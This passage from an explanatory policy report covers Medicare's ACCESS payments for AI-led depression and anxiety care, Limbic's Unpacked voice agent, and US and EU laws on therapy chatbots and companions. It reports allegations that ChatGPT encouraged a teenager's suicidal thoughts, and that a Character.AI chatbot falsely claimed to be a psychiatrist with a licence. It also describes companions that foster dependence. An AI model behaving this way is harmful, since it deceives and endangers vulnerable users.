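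An insurer could also get the same result without denying claims, by letting its network of therapists shrink and advertising a free app. Members who gave up looking for a therapist would never file a claim for it to deny. To detect this, investigators would have to compare how many members sought and found a therapist before and after the insurer introduced the app, preferably alongside similar plans that had not introduced one.

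## How Medicare pays for AI-led treatment of depression and anxiety

In July 2026, Medicare began paying companies a fixed yearly sum to treat depression and anxiety with the help of software. A company gets the full sum only if enough of its patients improve. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, calls the programme ACCESS. It will last ten years and also covers chronic pain and conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. People can join if they have Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, but not if they have Medicare Advantage.

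A company can take part without using a chatbot. It must enrol as a Medicare provider, appoint a doctor as medical director and follow state licensing rules, but it can largely choose how to treat people. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* describes two broad approaches: clinicians treat patients with the help of software, or software delivers the treatment under a clinician's supervision. Patients who join can still see any other Medicare clinician.

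### From enrolment to final payment

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the rates through 2027. For depression and anxiety, a company can receive up to $180 for a patient's first year and $90 for a further year. Medicare pays 80 percent of this, or up to $144 in the first year. The patient owes the rest, up to $36, which the company may waive if it does so for everyone.

The first year works as follows:

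1. The company obtains the patient's consent, and the patient completes the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. At least one score must be 10 or higher.
2. The company bills Medicare every month. CMS pays $12 for each of the first six months and then withholds the remaining $72.
3. The company reports new scores about every three months, and a final set towards the end of the year.
4. Twice a year, CMS looks at all the company's patients whose year has ended and decides how much of the withheld money to release.

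The company receives full payment if at least 50 percent of its patients reach their symptom targets. Below that, its payment falls in proportion, but by no more than half. The mental health software company Limbic tells referring organisations in *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* that participants "earn only when patients measurably improve". This is an exaggeration, because a company would keep half the payment even if none of its patients improved, although CMS could then remove it from the programme.

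Patients who drop out or lose contact count as failures, which gives companies a reason to keep trying to reach those who have stopped answering.

### What counts as improvement

Each patient has to meet a target on both questionnaires:

| Questionnaire | Starting score | Target |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 10 or higher | A fall of at least 5 points |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | Below 10 | A final score below 10 |
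| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 10 or higher | A fall of at least 4 points |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | Below 10 | A final score below 10 |

A man whose depression score falls five points, from 20 to 15, counts as a success even if his anxiety score rises from 8 to 9 and his depression is still moderately severe. If a woman's depression score falls four points, from 12 to 8, her treatment counts as a failure even though her depression is now mild. CMS explains that the targets represent the smallest clinically meaningful change, not the final goal of treatment, so a five-point improvement doesn't mean a patient has recovered. Measuring from each patient's starting point is still sensible, partly because it gives companies less reason to avoid people who are very ill.

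Companies can also report final scores up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later relapse doesn't cancel the success. The original application document required a final measurement at the end of the year, even for patients who had improved early, to make sure the improvement lasted. Symptoms go up and down, so a company that measures them often could submit the scores from a good two weeks. CMS will still collect later scores for monitoring and audits.

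The bigger weakness is that some patients would have improved anyway. Depressed people on the Therabot trial's waiting list came close to the five-point target, on average, without any chatbot. Medicare patients may improve more slowly, and the anxiety target makes success harder, but a company could still earn much of its payment from improvement it did not cause.

### Treatment from another provider

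CMS also reduces the payment if too many patients start similar treatment elsewhere. It calls this "substitute" care, meaning care from another provider that duplicates what the company is supposed to deliver. For depression and anxiety, the current list contains four services:

- A psychiatric diagnostic evaluation.
- A digital mental health treatment device, including the monthly treatment that goes with it.
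- Setting up remote therapeutic monitoring, in which a clinician follows a patient's progress through a device or app.
- The start of collaborative care, in which a primary care practice treats the patient with advice from a psychiatrist.

The company gets its full payment if at least 90 percent of its patients start none of these with another Medicare provider during the year. Below 90 percent, the payment again falls in proportion, by at most a quarter. CMS counts patients, although Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* describes the rule as a limit on spending. A patient who has one evaluation therefore counts the same as one who goes on to have forty therapy sessions. The company bears any reduction, while the other provider is paid as usual and the patient loses no benefits.

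Ordinary psychotherapy sessions were on CMS's first list, in the Request for Applications, but are not on the current one. A patient who already sees a therapist can therefore continue without costing the company anything.

The change does less for patients who want to start seeing a therapist. Psychologists and other therapists commonly bill a new patient's first appointment as a psychiatric diagnostic evaluation, which CMS added to the list when it removed psychotherapy. The rule therefore still gives a company a reason not to encourage its patients to find a new therapist, even though the therapy itself no longer counts.

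### A company with 1,000 patients

Suppose a company treats 1,000 people for a full first year and bills for every month, and that 40 percent of them reach their targets and 15 percent start substitute care. The formulas and limits come from the Request for Applications, and the thresholds are the current ones.

| | Symptom targets | Substitute care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who count in the company's favour | 400 who reached both targets (40%) | 850 who did not start it (85%) |
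| Share needed for full payment | 50% | 90% |
| Share of payment earned | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 85 ÷ 90 = 94.4% |
| Reduction | 20% | 5.6% |
| Largest possible reduction | 50% | 25% |

CMS applies only the larger reduction, so the company loses 20 percent of Medicare's full payment, which would be $144,000 for 1,000 patients at $144 each. The company receives $72,000 during the year and $43,200 afterwards, for a total of $115,200. If it also collected $36 from every patient, its total income would be $151,200.

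The substitute care doesn't lower this company's payment, because the reduction for missed targets is larger and only the larger reduction applies. With 40 percent of patients reaching their targets, the substitute rule would lower the payment further only if more than 28 percent began care elsewhere.

By contrast, once a tenth of the 1,000 patients at a company that meets its symptom targets have started substitute care, each further patient who does so costs the company $160, more than the $144 Medicare pays to treat that person. Successful companies therefore have the strongest financial reason to keep patients away from new therapists, though their patients may also have less need of one.

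The symptom rule also creates an uneven incentive. Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional patient who reaches the targets earns this company $288. Further successes beyond 500 earn nothing more, and below 250 the payment has already fallen by the maximum, so another failure doesn't reduce it. CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were, which may give successful companies a reason to keep improving.

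### What $180 pays for

Medicare pays roughly $100 for a 45-minute psychotherapy session, depending on the location and the therapist's qualifications. The full first-year payment for AI-led treatment would cover fewer than two such sessions. A primary care doctor can earn up to about $100 a year for reading the company's updates and recording any action taken, which is more than half of what the company can earn for treating the patient.

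Anh Kremer, an executive at Sagent Behavioral Health in Minnesota, welcomed ACCESS until CMS published the payment rates. "The economics just don't work," she said, as quoted by Becker's Behavioral Health. If employing a psychologist costs $144,000 a year, the full Medicare payment for 1,000 patients would cover one psychologist and nothing else. A psychologist working 1,800 hours a year would have less than two hours for each patient.

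Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, also thinks the rates are low, but he sees this as a reason to use AI. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, he said the idea of using technology to get results at lower cost was "almost baked into the payment rate". *CMS math*, a newsletter from the digital health investor Rock Health, similarly interprets the rates as a push for automation over heavy clinician involvement. Kremer and Harper largely agree about what the rates will pay for, but disagree about whether Medicare should pay for it.

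The best argument for ACCESS is that it pays for results. A therapist who charges by the session earns the same whether or not the patient gets better, and may earn more from a patient who recovers slowly. Harper hopes other payers will also start "paying for outcomes delivered, not services rendered". If software can help many people who would otherwise get no treatment, a low rate lets Medicare reach more of them for the same money.

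This argument is much weaker for a patient who turns out to need treatment from a person. During the year, the company can't bill Medicare separately for anything it does for that patient. If one of its clinicians takes over and provides ten sessions, the company has to pay for them out of the same $144. Sending the patient to an outside psychiatrist avoids that cost, but the psychiatrist's first evaluation may count as substitute care.

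CMS requires companies to refer patients whose needs exceed what they can provide, and the 10 percent allowance leaves room for some referrals. A patient who would have counted as a failure may also improve under a clinician's care, which would be worth $288 to a company below the threshold, but that would pay for only about three sessions at Medicare's rates. The payment system therefore depends on companies making referrals that are often against their financial interests.

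### Unpacked, a therapist's voice on the telephone

Limbic began offering a service called Unpacked to Medicare patients on 27 August 2026. An AI voice agent phones patients at scheduled times for 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The service works on a landline, so patients don't need a smartphone or an internet connection. The voice is female by default, but patients can change it. According to Innolitics, patients can also check in with the agent at any time.

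Licensed clinicians supervise the treatment. According to a Limbic press release published by City AM, the agent conducts sessions between patients' contacts with these clinicians, who review each patient's progress and what was said. The clinicians also receive real-time safety alerts and can change the treatment or take it over. Patricia Taylor, Limbic's head of clinical operations, said, "This is not AI replacing a therapist". A clinician is still responsible for each patient, but the agent does the talking that a therapist would otherwise do, and the press release doesn't specify how much time a clinician spends with each person.

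Harper points out that few older people receive therapy, so many of Unpacked's patients might otherwise have had no treatment. But Unpacked may be replacing a therapist for patients who would have found one, even though CMS calls the therapist the "substitute".

Unpacked excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and people over 80 with signs of frailty. Patients must also speak English, according to MedTech Dive. Many of these exclusions come from CMS, whose list for all companies treating depression and anxiety also includes pregnancy and hospice care. The exclusions make the service safer, but some of the people who most need treatment still have to rely on overstretched therapists.

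Limbic tested its system's therapeutic skill in single written sessions with volunteers, which provide only indirect evidence about months of phone calls with older patients. Harper says a recent Limbic study found that patients formed a better working relationship with a voice agent than with a text version. That could help treatment, but a sympathetic voice that is always available might also become hard for a lonely person to give up. ACCESS doesn't measure dependence, so it would not detect this.

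The payment system gives Limbic little reason to encourage emotional dependence. Because the fee is flat, frequent calls add costs but no revenue. Keeping a patient for a second year brings in at most $90, or $72 after Limbic waives the patient's share.

#### How patients are recruited

Limbic markets Unpacked to accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings if their patients cost Medicare less than expected. Limbic offers to search an organisation's claims data for suitable patients and enrol them in their physician's name, with the physician's approval and a period in which patients can opt out. CMS requires a company to explain that participation is voluntary and record the patient's informed consent before enrolment, so the chance to opt out is not enough on its own.

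These organisations have a financial reason to prefer ACCESS to a therapist. CMS expects to leave ACCESS payments out of its calculation of their savings until 2028, while bills for ordinary therapy generally count as spending. An organisation that refers a depressed patient to Unpacked pays nothing and may benefit if the patient later needs less hospital care. Limbic presents this as a reason to "start now". The incentive will weaken in 2028, when CMS begins to include the payments, but $144 a year will still be much less than a course of human therapy costs.

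### Entry without FDA authorisation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorise software intended to treat a disease before a company can sell it. Unpacked has no such authorisation, but Limbic can offer it because the FDA accepted it into a pilot called TEMPO. Under the pilot, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means it chooses not to enforce certain rules that apply to a product.

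The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits this exemption to products that are part of clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and do not pose a potentially serious risk to patients. Manufacturers can offer these products for treatment only within ACCESS, must collect performance data, and should eventually apply for ordinary authorisation. The FDA expects to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, including one for depression and anxiety.

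By 21 August, the FDA's digital device pilot had accepted four companies, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* in Becker's Behavioral Health. One of them, SonderMind, treats depression and anxiety like Unpacked, but its app is for use alongside therapy or medication. Unpacked delivers the therapy itself, so it is the more important test of whether software can take over a therapist's work.

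Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies, Harper told Fierce Healthcare. The FDA looks for data showing that a device is adequately safe and for "a reasonable expectation that the device could provide patient benefit". It says it has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the devices in the pilot for these uses. Innolitics infers from the FDA's decision that the agency found enough clinical evidence to put Unpacked on the market, which is true only in this limited sense.

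CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* requires companies to tell patients that the device is in an FDA pilot and that some of their data will go to the agency. A patient could easily assume that a treatment Medicare pays for has already been shown to work, so it matters how companies explain that it is still being tested.

### Private insurers and Germany's health apps

CMS is encouraging private insurers to copy ACCESS and offers them its billing codes, a model contract and a system for reporting results. Medicare Advantage insurers need no special permission to do so, and CMS says they could generally count such payments as spending on care rather than overhead under Medicare Advantage's minimum-spending rule.

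Medicaid insurers can substitute one service for another more directly. With a state's approval, they can offer a cheaper service in place of one that Medicaid normally covers, provided it is medically appropriate and the patient is willing. CMS suggests that states could approve services like those in ACCESS this way. If a state approved an AI-led service as an alternative to therapy, that would be the clearest official example yet of a payer offering software instead of a clinician. The requirement that patients be willing would offer little protection to those who couldn't find a therapist.

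Germany has paid for health apps since 2020. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe any app on an official list, and the public insurers that cover about nine in ten Germans must pay for it. A maker normally has to show in a comparative study that its app benefits patients. An app without this evidence can go on the list temporarily while its maker runs the study. Many of the listed apps treat mental health problems, mostly through structured exercises rather than open conversation with a language model.

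German insurers typically pay a few hundred euros for about three months' use of an app, far more than Medicare pays for a year of Unpacked. Most of the German price doesn't depend on whether the individual patient improves. Germany relies mainly on testing each app against a comparison group, which is the better way to show that the app caused an improvement. ACCESS relies on each company's results with its own patients, which makes it better at detecting an app that worked in a trial but helps few people in ordinary use.

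### The patients who are turned away at random

ACCESS also has a control group, but the comparison tests the programme as a whole. In the first year, CMS randomly assigns about one in ten applicants to this group. For 12 months, they can't use ACCESS for the condition they applied for, but they keep all their usual Medicare benefits. CMS will use Medicare claims, surveys and other data to compare the groups' costs, use of care and health.

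Comparing these groups could provide some of the best evidence so far on whether AI-led services replace therapists. Medicare pays for therapy in both groups, so its claims will show how many people in each saw a therapist. If the people who could join ACCESS had fewer sessions than the control group, the offer of ACCESS would probably be why. To tell whether they had recovered or had gone without therapy they still needed, the evaluators would also have to survey the control group about its symptoms.

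The overall result may show little about AI, because some companies in ACCESS will rely more on clinicians than others. To learn about Unpacked, CMS would have to analyse Limbic's applicants separately. The results for a small service would be imprecise, because the control group will have only about 100 people for every 900 enrolled. CMS may also reduce or abandon the random assignment after the first year. The first patients to use Unpacked won't complete their year until late August 2027.

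## Which laws already apply to therapy chatbots and companions

Limbic can offer Unpacked because the FDA chose not to enforce its usual rules for medical devices. Most therapy chatbots and companions don't come under those rules at all. Other laws apply, including rules about who may practise therapy, state laws written for companions and the ordinary law on defective products. Legislators and courts have mostly focused on suicide, deception and children, so these laws do less for adults who become dependent and barely limit a company's power to withdraw a chatbot or an insurer's choice of what to pay for.

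### Is it a medical device?

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) explains that the agency can infer this intention from how a company describes, designs and distributes its product. A program is therefore a device if the company advertises it as a treatment for depression, but a very similar program may not be if the company says only that it helps people unwind after work.

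Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Most mental health apps are sold or offered as wellness products, without FDA review. ChatGPT is not reviewed either, because OpenAI offers it for almost any task and not as a treatment. The use a company intends matters more than how customers use the product, even though more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to the law firm Steptoe.

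The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some devices, a policy called enforcement discretion. One example it considers low-risk is an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" for moments of anxiety.

A company can't rely entirely on calling its product "wellness". If it advertised a fall in users' depression scores, like the one Slingshot measured with Ash, it would struggle to argue that the product was unrelated to a disease.

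#### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers to consider a hypothetical adult with major depression who refuses therapy but is willing to use a prescription chatbot at home. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers thought such a product could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas. They also worried that it might generate false information or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to look for physical causes of the symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case the patient got worse.

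The advisers doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison for trials of these products, which counts against the design of the Therabot trial. For chatbots that diagnose and treat people without a clinician, they asked for long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators, and suggested that makers might have to show that such a chatbot performs as well as one with human involvement. The main studies of Therabot, Limbic's app and Ash would not count as independent.

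The FDA's advisers also discussed dependence. They listed "unhealthy parasocial relationships", meaning one-sided attachments to a chatbot that seems human, among the risks. They wanted labels to warn against overuse and suggested that a device could monitor and limit screen time. For children, they thought makers should develop a separate version for each age group. The FDA doesn't have to follow this advice.

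At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices in total. A month later it cleared an UpDoc app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. UpDoc calls it the first medical software in which patients talk to a language model. Steptoe points out that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. A therapist's decisions are harder to separate from the conversation. By July 2026, the FDA had still not authorised any AI device for mental health.

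#### Ash leaves Britain

In Britain, too, whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it. Slingshot withdrew Ash from Britain in January 2026, while ChatGPT and other general-purpose chatbots remained available. Slingshot built Ash for mental health, so it would struggle to deny that Ash has a medical purpose, and showing that a medical device is safe and effective takes time and money. OpenAI doesn't have to show this for ChatGPT, even though many people use it for the same problems.

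This seems backwards if the aim is to protect people in distress. A user who lost Ash could immediately send the same message to ChatGPT. Slingshot had at least published a check of how Ash handled possible crises. The rule also favours companies that claim little, because a maker that never mentions depression or runs a trial has less to prove.

A company's claims affect what people do. Someone who believes an app is treatment may stop looking for a therapist, while few people would mistake a program they also use for recipes for treatment. Slingshot's study of Ash had no comparison group, so it could not have shown a regulator that the app worked, and Britain may not have lost an effective treatment. The more serious problem is that a rule based on a product's intended purpose protects few people, since most people who seek emotional support from AI seem to use products that weren't built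 for it.

Device law can deal with dependence if the regulator treats it as a risk of the product, as the FDA's advisers did. The maker of an authorised device may also need the FDA's approval for a significant change, although the two can agree on a plan for future changes in advance. An overnight change like Replika's would therefore be harder to make in an authorised therapy chatbot. The company could still shut the chatbot down, and an insurer could still choose whether to pay for it.

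### Is it practising therapy without a licence?

States decide who may practise therapy, and in 2025 three of them passed laws that affect therapy chatbots. Illinois and Nevada regulate AI in licensed mental health care without defining chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). Utah wrote its law specifically for mental health chatbots.

| | Illinois, HB 1806 | Nevada, AB 406 | Utah, HB 452 |
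|---|---|---|---|
| May a company offer AI as therapy? | No, only a licensed professional may provide therapy | No, and it may not claim that its AI can provide such care | Yes, under certain conditions |
| What may therapists use AI for? | Administration and support, but not therapeutic conversation | Administrative tasks | The law doesn't restrict this |
| Rules on users' data and advertising | None | None | Limits on both |
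| Largest fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

In June 2026, Rhode Island followed Illinois in banning AI therapy. The Illinois law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a company can again avoid the rule by not calling its product therapy. A service like Unpacked, which openly provides therapy, would be harder to exempt. Medicare's willingness to pay doesn't resolve the conflict with state law, because CMS requires companies to follow state licensing rules.

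Of these laws, the Illinois ban comes closest to prohibiting the replacement of therapists with chatbots, since an insurer there could not offer members a chatbot as their therapy. But the ban doesn't require the insurer to pay for a therapist or add one to its network. A student who can't afford therapy may be left with ChatGPT, which is not presented as therapy.

Utah regulates more of how companies do business. Its law covers generative AI chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. The company must tell users that they are talking to AI. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the law as restricting both advertisements inside conversations and the sharing of chat logs for advertising. A company can gain a legal defence by filing a written policy with the state. The policy must show, among other things, that licensed therapists helped develop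 the chatbot and that the company puts users' safety ahead of engagement or profit.

This is one of the few provisions in US law aimed at the incentive to keep people talking. It is weak because the policy is optional and the state would have to find out whether the company followed it. A company that charges a flat subscription could also comply with the advertising rules and still profit from users who feel unable to cancel.

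Comparing Illinois with Utah would help show the effect of Illinois's ban. If the ban protects human care, surveys should find that the number of people seeing therapists has risen in Illinois relative to Utah. If it mostly moves people to general-purpose chatbots, that number should hardly change.

States can also use older licensing laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over the unlicensed practice of medicine. JCOTS reports that a character named Emilie had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", and Steptoe adds that one of the company's chatbots gave an invalid licence number. Tennessee has specifically prohibited AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Such rules prevent chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed professionals, but they don't help someone who knows that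 the chatbot is not a therapist and prefers it.

### Is it a companion that must protect its users?

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service chatbots, workplace productivity tools, some video game characters and standalone voice devices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out what operators must do:

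- They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human.
- They must have a published protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content that involves suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexual content.
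- From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

A user whom a violation injures can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. They must also tell all users, not only minors, that the companion isn't human, and remind them every three hours in a continuing conversation. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

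These rules suit emergencies better than dependence. A student who talks to her companion for only five minutes a night, but panics whenever it is offline, would never see a three-hour reminder. A widow who talks to hers for two hours a day wouldn't see one either, though she may not need it. Telling people that a chatbot isn't human may also do little to prevent attachment, since Weizenbaum's secretary became attached to ELIZA even though she knew it was only a program.

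#### The laws signed in 2026

Twelve chatbot laws appear to have been enacted in 2026. Gluck and Fryc listed 16 enacted laws in late August, and the Future of Privacy Forum dates five of them to 2025. The other eleven came from Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California added a twelfth in September. JCOTS counts 16 laws signed in 2026, but that figure seems to include earlier ones.

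Most of the new laws resemble California's first one. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes their common structure as a few duties towards all users, usually disclosure and a response to signs of self-harm, plus stricter rules for minors. The laws differ mainly in which chatbots they cover. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska include any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation, so a company there can't avoid the rules by saying that its product isn't a companion.

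Several laws address tactics that make companions hard to leave, but only for minors. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon requires operators to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with underage users. That would cover a companion that tells a teenager it needs them to stay. Washington's law restricts asking minors for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship", according to a summary in the IAPP's *A view from DC*. That restriction would not protect the BIMOBIMO user who said she had to pay to continue making up with her AI boyfriend, because she was an adult.

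Many of these rules are not yet in force. The law school WashU Law lists the starting dates for four of the laws.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Some of its protections | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Companions | No simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors; users can sue for $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Companions | Hourly reminders for minors that the chatbot isn't human; protocols for suicidal thoughts and eating disorders | 1 January 2027 |
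| Idaho, SB 1297 | Most public conversational AI | Reminders for minors every three hours | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | Most public conversational AI | Reminders for minors every three hours | 1 July 2027 |

California's second law, SB 1119, goes furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A June version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. It also banned "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, advertising in their chats and discouraging them from taking breaks.

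Protections for minors could also affect adults, because an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone those protections (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most companies will probably check ages, since adults who pay for a companion would resent a time limit meant for children. Age checks may require companies to collect more information about people who already tell them a great deal.

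The companies have helped shape these laws. OpenAI supported SB 1119, though a company's support for a law isn't evidence that the law is weak. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that exempts some of their key products. JCOTS says that many advocacy groups stopped supporting SB 243 after its authors made changes at the industry's request, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. These exemptions matter because a lonely person can also form an attachment to an exempt product.

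None of the provisions described here stops a company from retiring an adult's companion without notice, requires it to let users keep a copy, or specifies what insurers must pay for.

#### Federal law and the states

Congress has not replaced the state laws with a national one. By August 2026, the House of Representatives had passed one bill with chatbot rules, but JCOTS found that no federal chatbot bill had become law. None appears to have become law since. An executive order in December 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS says this led several states to focus on minors, which helps explain why adults have fewer protections.

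An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. A draft House bill that month would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Most companion laws might survive even if the bill passed, because they regulate companies that offer chatbots to the public, not model training.

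### Who pays for harm?

Families who sue over a death usually claim negligence and product liability, which don't require a law specific to chatbots. They have to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the death.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had developed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlements compensated the families, but because there was no trial, no court in these cases ruled on whether a company is liable for an attachment its product creates.

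The cases against OpenAI are still open. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them. They say OpenAI added humanlike features that made users attached, weakened its safeguards and failed to act when its monitoring flagged his messages. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, that he got around its warnings, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

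Either side could use that last figure. It shows that the safeguards worked in one sense, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation. Steptoe reported that by July 2026 a San Francisco court had combined a dozen cases about ChatGPT's role in suicides and other mental health harms into a single proceeding.

State governments have also sued. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, accusing it of using addictive design to hook minors. Of these cases, Kentucky's challenges dependence most directly. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company promotes ChatGPT in a way that leads people to believe the chatbot has clinical expertise. If Florida wins, companies might no longer be able to avoid responsibility for health advice just by calling their chatbots general-purpose.

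Product liability works poorly for harm that builds slowly. A man who drifted away from his friends over two years of using a companion would have to show that the companion caused it, and no experiment has shown that heavy use has this effect. Someone who grieves for a retired chatbot would probably have an even weaker case, since companies' terms of service usually let them change or end a product. The lawsuits described here target the companies that made or backed the chatbots, not insurers, so they won't settle who is responsible if a health plan sends a depressed member to a chatbot and the member gets worse.

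### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companions in September 2025. It sent compulsory orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to JCOTS, the agency wanted to know what the companies had done to evaluate their chatbots' safety as companions, limit harm to children and teenagers, and inform users and parents about the risks.

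In the orders, the FTC also asks how the companies make money from engagement and how they use what people tell their chatbots. The inquiry therefore comes closer than any state law to examining whether operators profit from attachment, and the FTC can demand internal records that researchers can't get. But the inquiry is a study and imposes no new duties. The FTC began a similar inquiry into social media companies in December 2020 and published its report almost four years later.

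The Federal Trade Commission can already punish deception. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, the online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. This power covers what companies do with what users tell them, but it is less useful against a company that is honest about its business and whose customers find it hard to leave.

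### What European Union law covers

The EU also defines a medical device by its maker's intended purpose, so a therapy chatbot may need approval while ChatGPT does not. The EU's AI Act applies to both. Since August 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

The Act also bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike most American rules on manipulation, this ban protects adults. A companion that persuaded a disabled user to give up human help might break it. The farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested probably would not, because keeping someone for another 80 seconds is hard to describe as significant harm.

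EU data protection law gives users some power over a chatbot's owner. They can ask for a copy of the personal data they supplied, in a form they can take to another service, and in many cases they can have it deleted. A user could take her messages with her, but not the model that answered them. Regulators can also impose fines. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million in 2025, two years after its order against the app. National governments still decide what their health systems and insurers pay for.

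New EU rules on product liability cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. They expressly include software, and they count medically recognised damage to psychological health as an injury. A person who developed severe depression could seek compensation if she could show that a defective chatbot caused it. Someone who was dependent on a chatbot but had no other illness would find it harder to claim, because chatbot dependence has no diagnosis of its own.

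## Options for governing ownership, payment and access

Existing laws do little about companies that profit from an adult's attachment, owners that withdraw a companion without notice, or insurers that would rather pay for software than for human care. Governments could write rules for each of these problems. They could also increase the supply of care so that fewer people have a chatbot as their only option.

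### A general duty of care

A company that controls an AI companion can influence people who have grown attached to it. Fraser and colleagues call this "control through intimacy" and argue that rules against particular harms, such as messages encouraging suicide, don't address it. They propose a general duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. People who benefit from others' reliance on them, such as trustees, already have stricter legal duties.

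Suppose a company's own tests suggest that a warmer voice leads some adults to stop seeing their friends. Most state companion laws would let the company release the voice anyway. A duty of care would require it to act on the finding, perhaps by changing the voice or limiting who could use it.

Companies would object that they couldn't tell in advance what the duty required or how much they might have to pay. Similar pressure prevailed in Britain, which first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms. According to Fraser and colleagues, the final law was in effect a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them. Under the researchers' own proposal, a company could not satisfy the duty just by completing a checklist. Specific rules would remain for known dangers, regulators and companies would develop guidance together, and courts would limit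 the duty through established ideas such as reasonableness.

This fairly answers the complaint about vagueness, but gradual harm would be as hard to prove as it is under product liability law. The duty would work better if a regulator could act before anyone sued, by examining what a company's tests had found and how it responded. Australia has part of such a system. The industry drafted a safety code that the country's online safety regulator approves and enforces, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. The code requires companies to assess risks, handle complaints and report every year, but it has few provisions on unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

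Goutbeek, of the European Policy Centre, proposes a narrower duty that would depend on how people use a chatbot rather than how its maker describes it, so it would cover ChatGPT as well as products like Ash. Companies would have to involve clinicians in design, monitor outcomes and refer people to professional care when appropriate. They could not use guilt to keep someone talking or present a chatbot as being in love with the user. A company that didn't want these obligations would have to actively discourage people from using its chatbot for their health. Some companies might find it cheaper to turn distressed people away, which could harm those who have nobody else to talk to at midnight.

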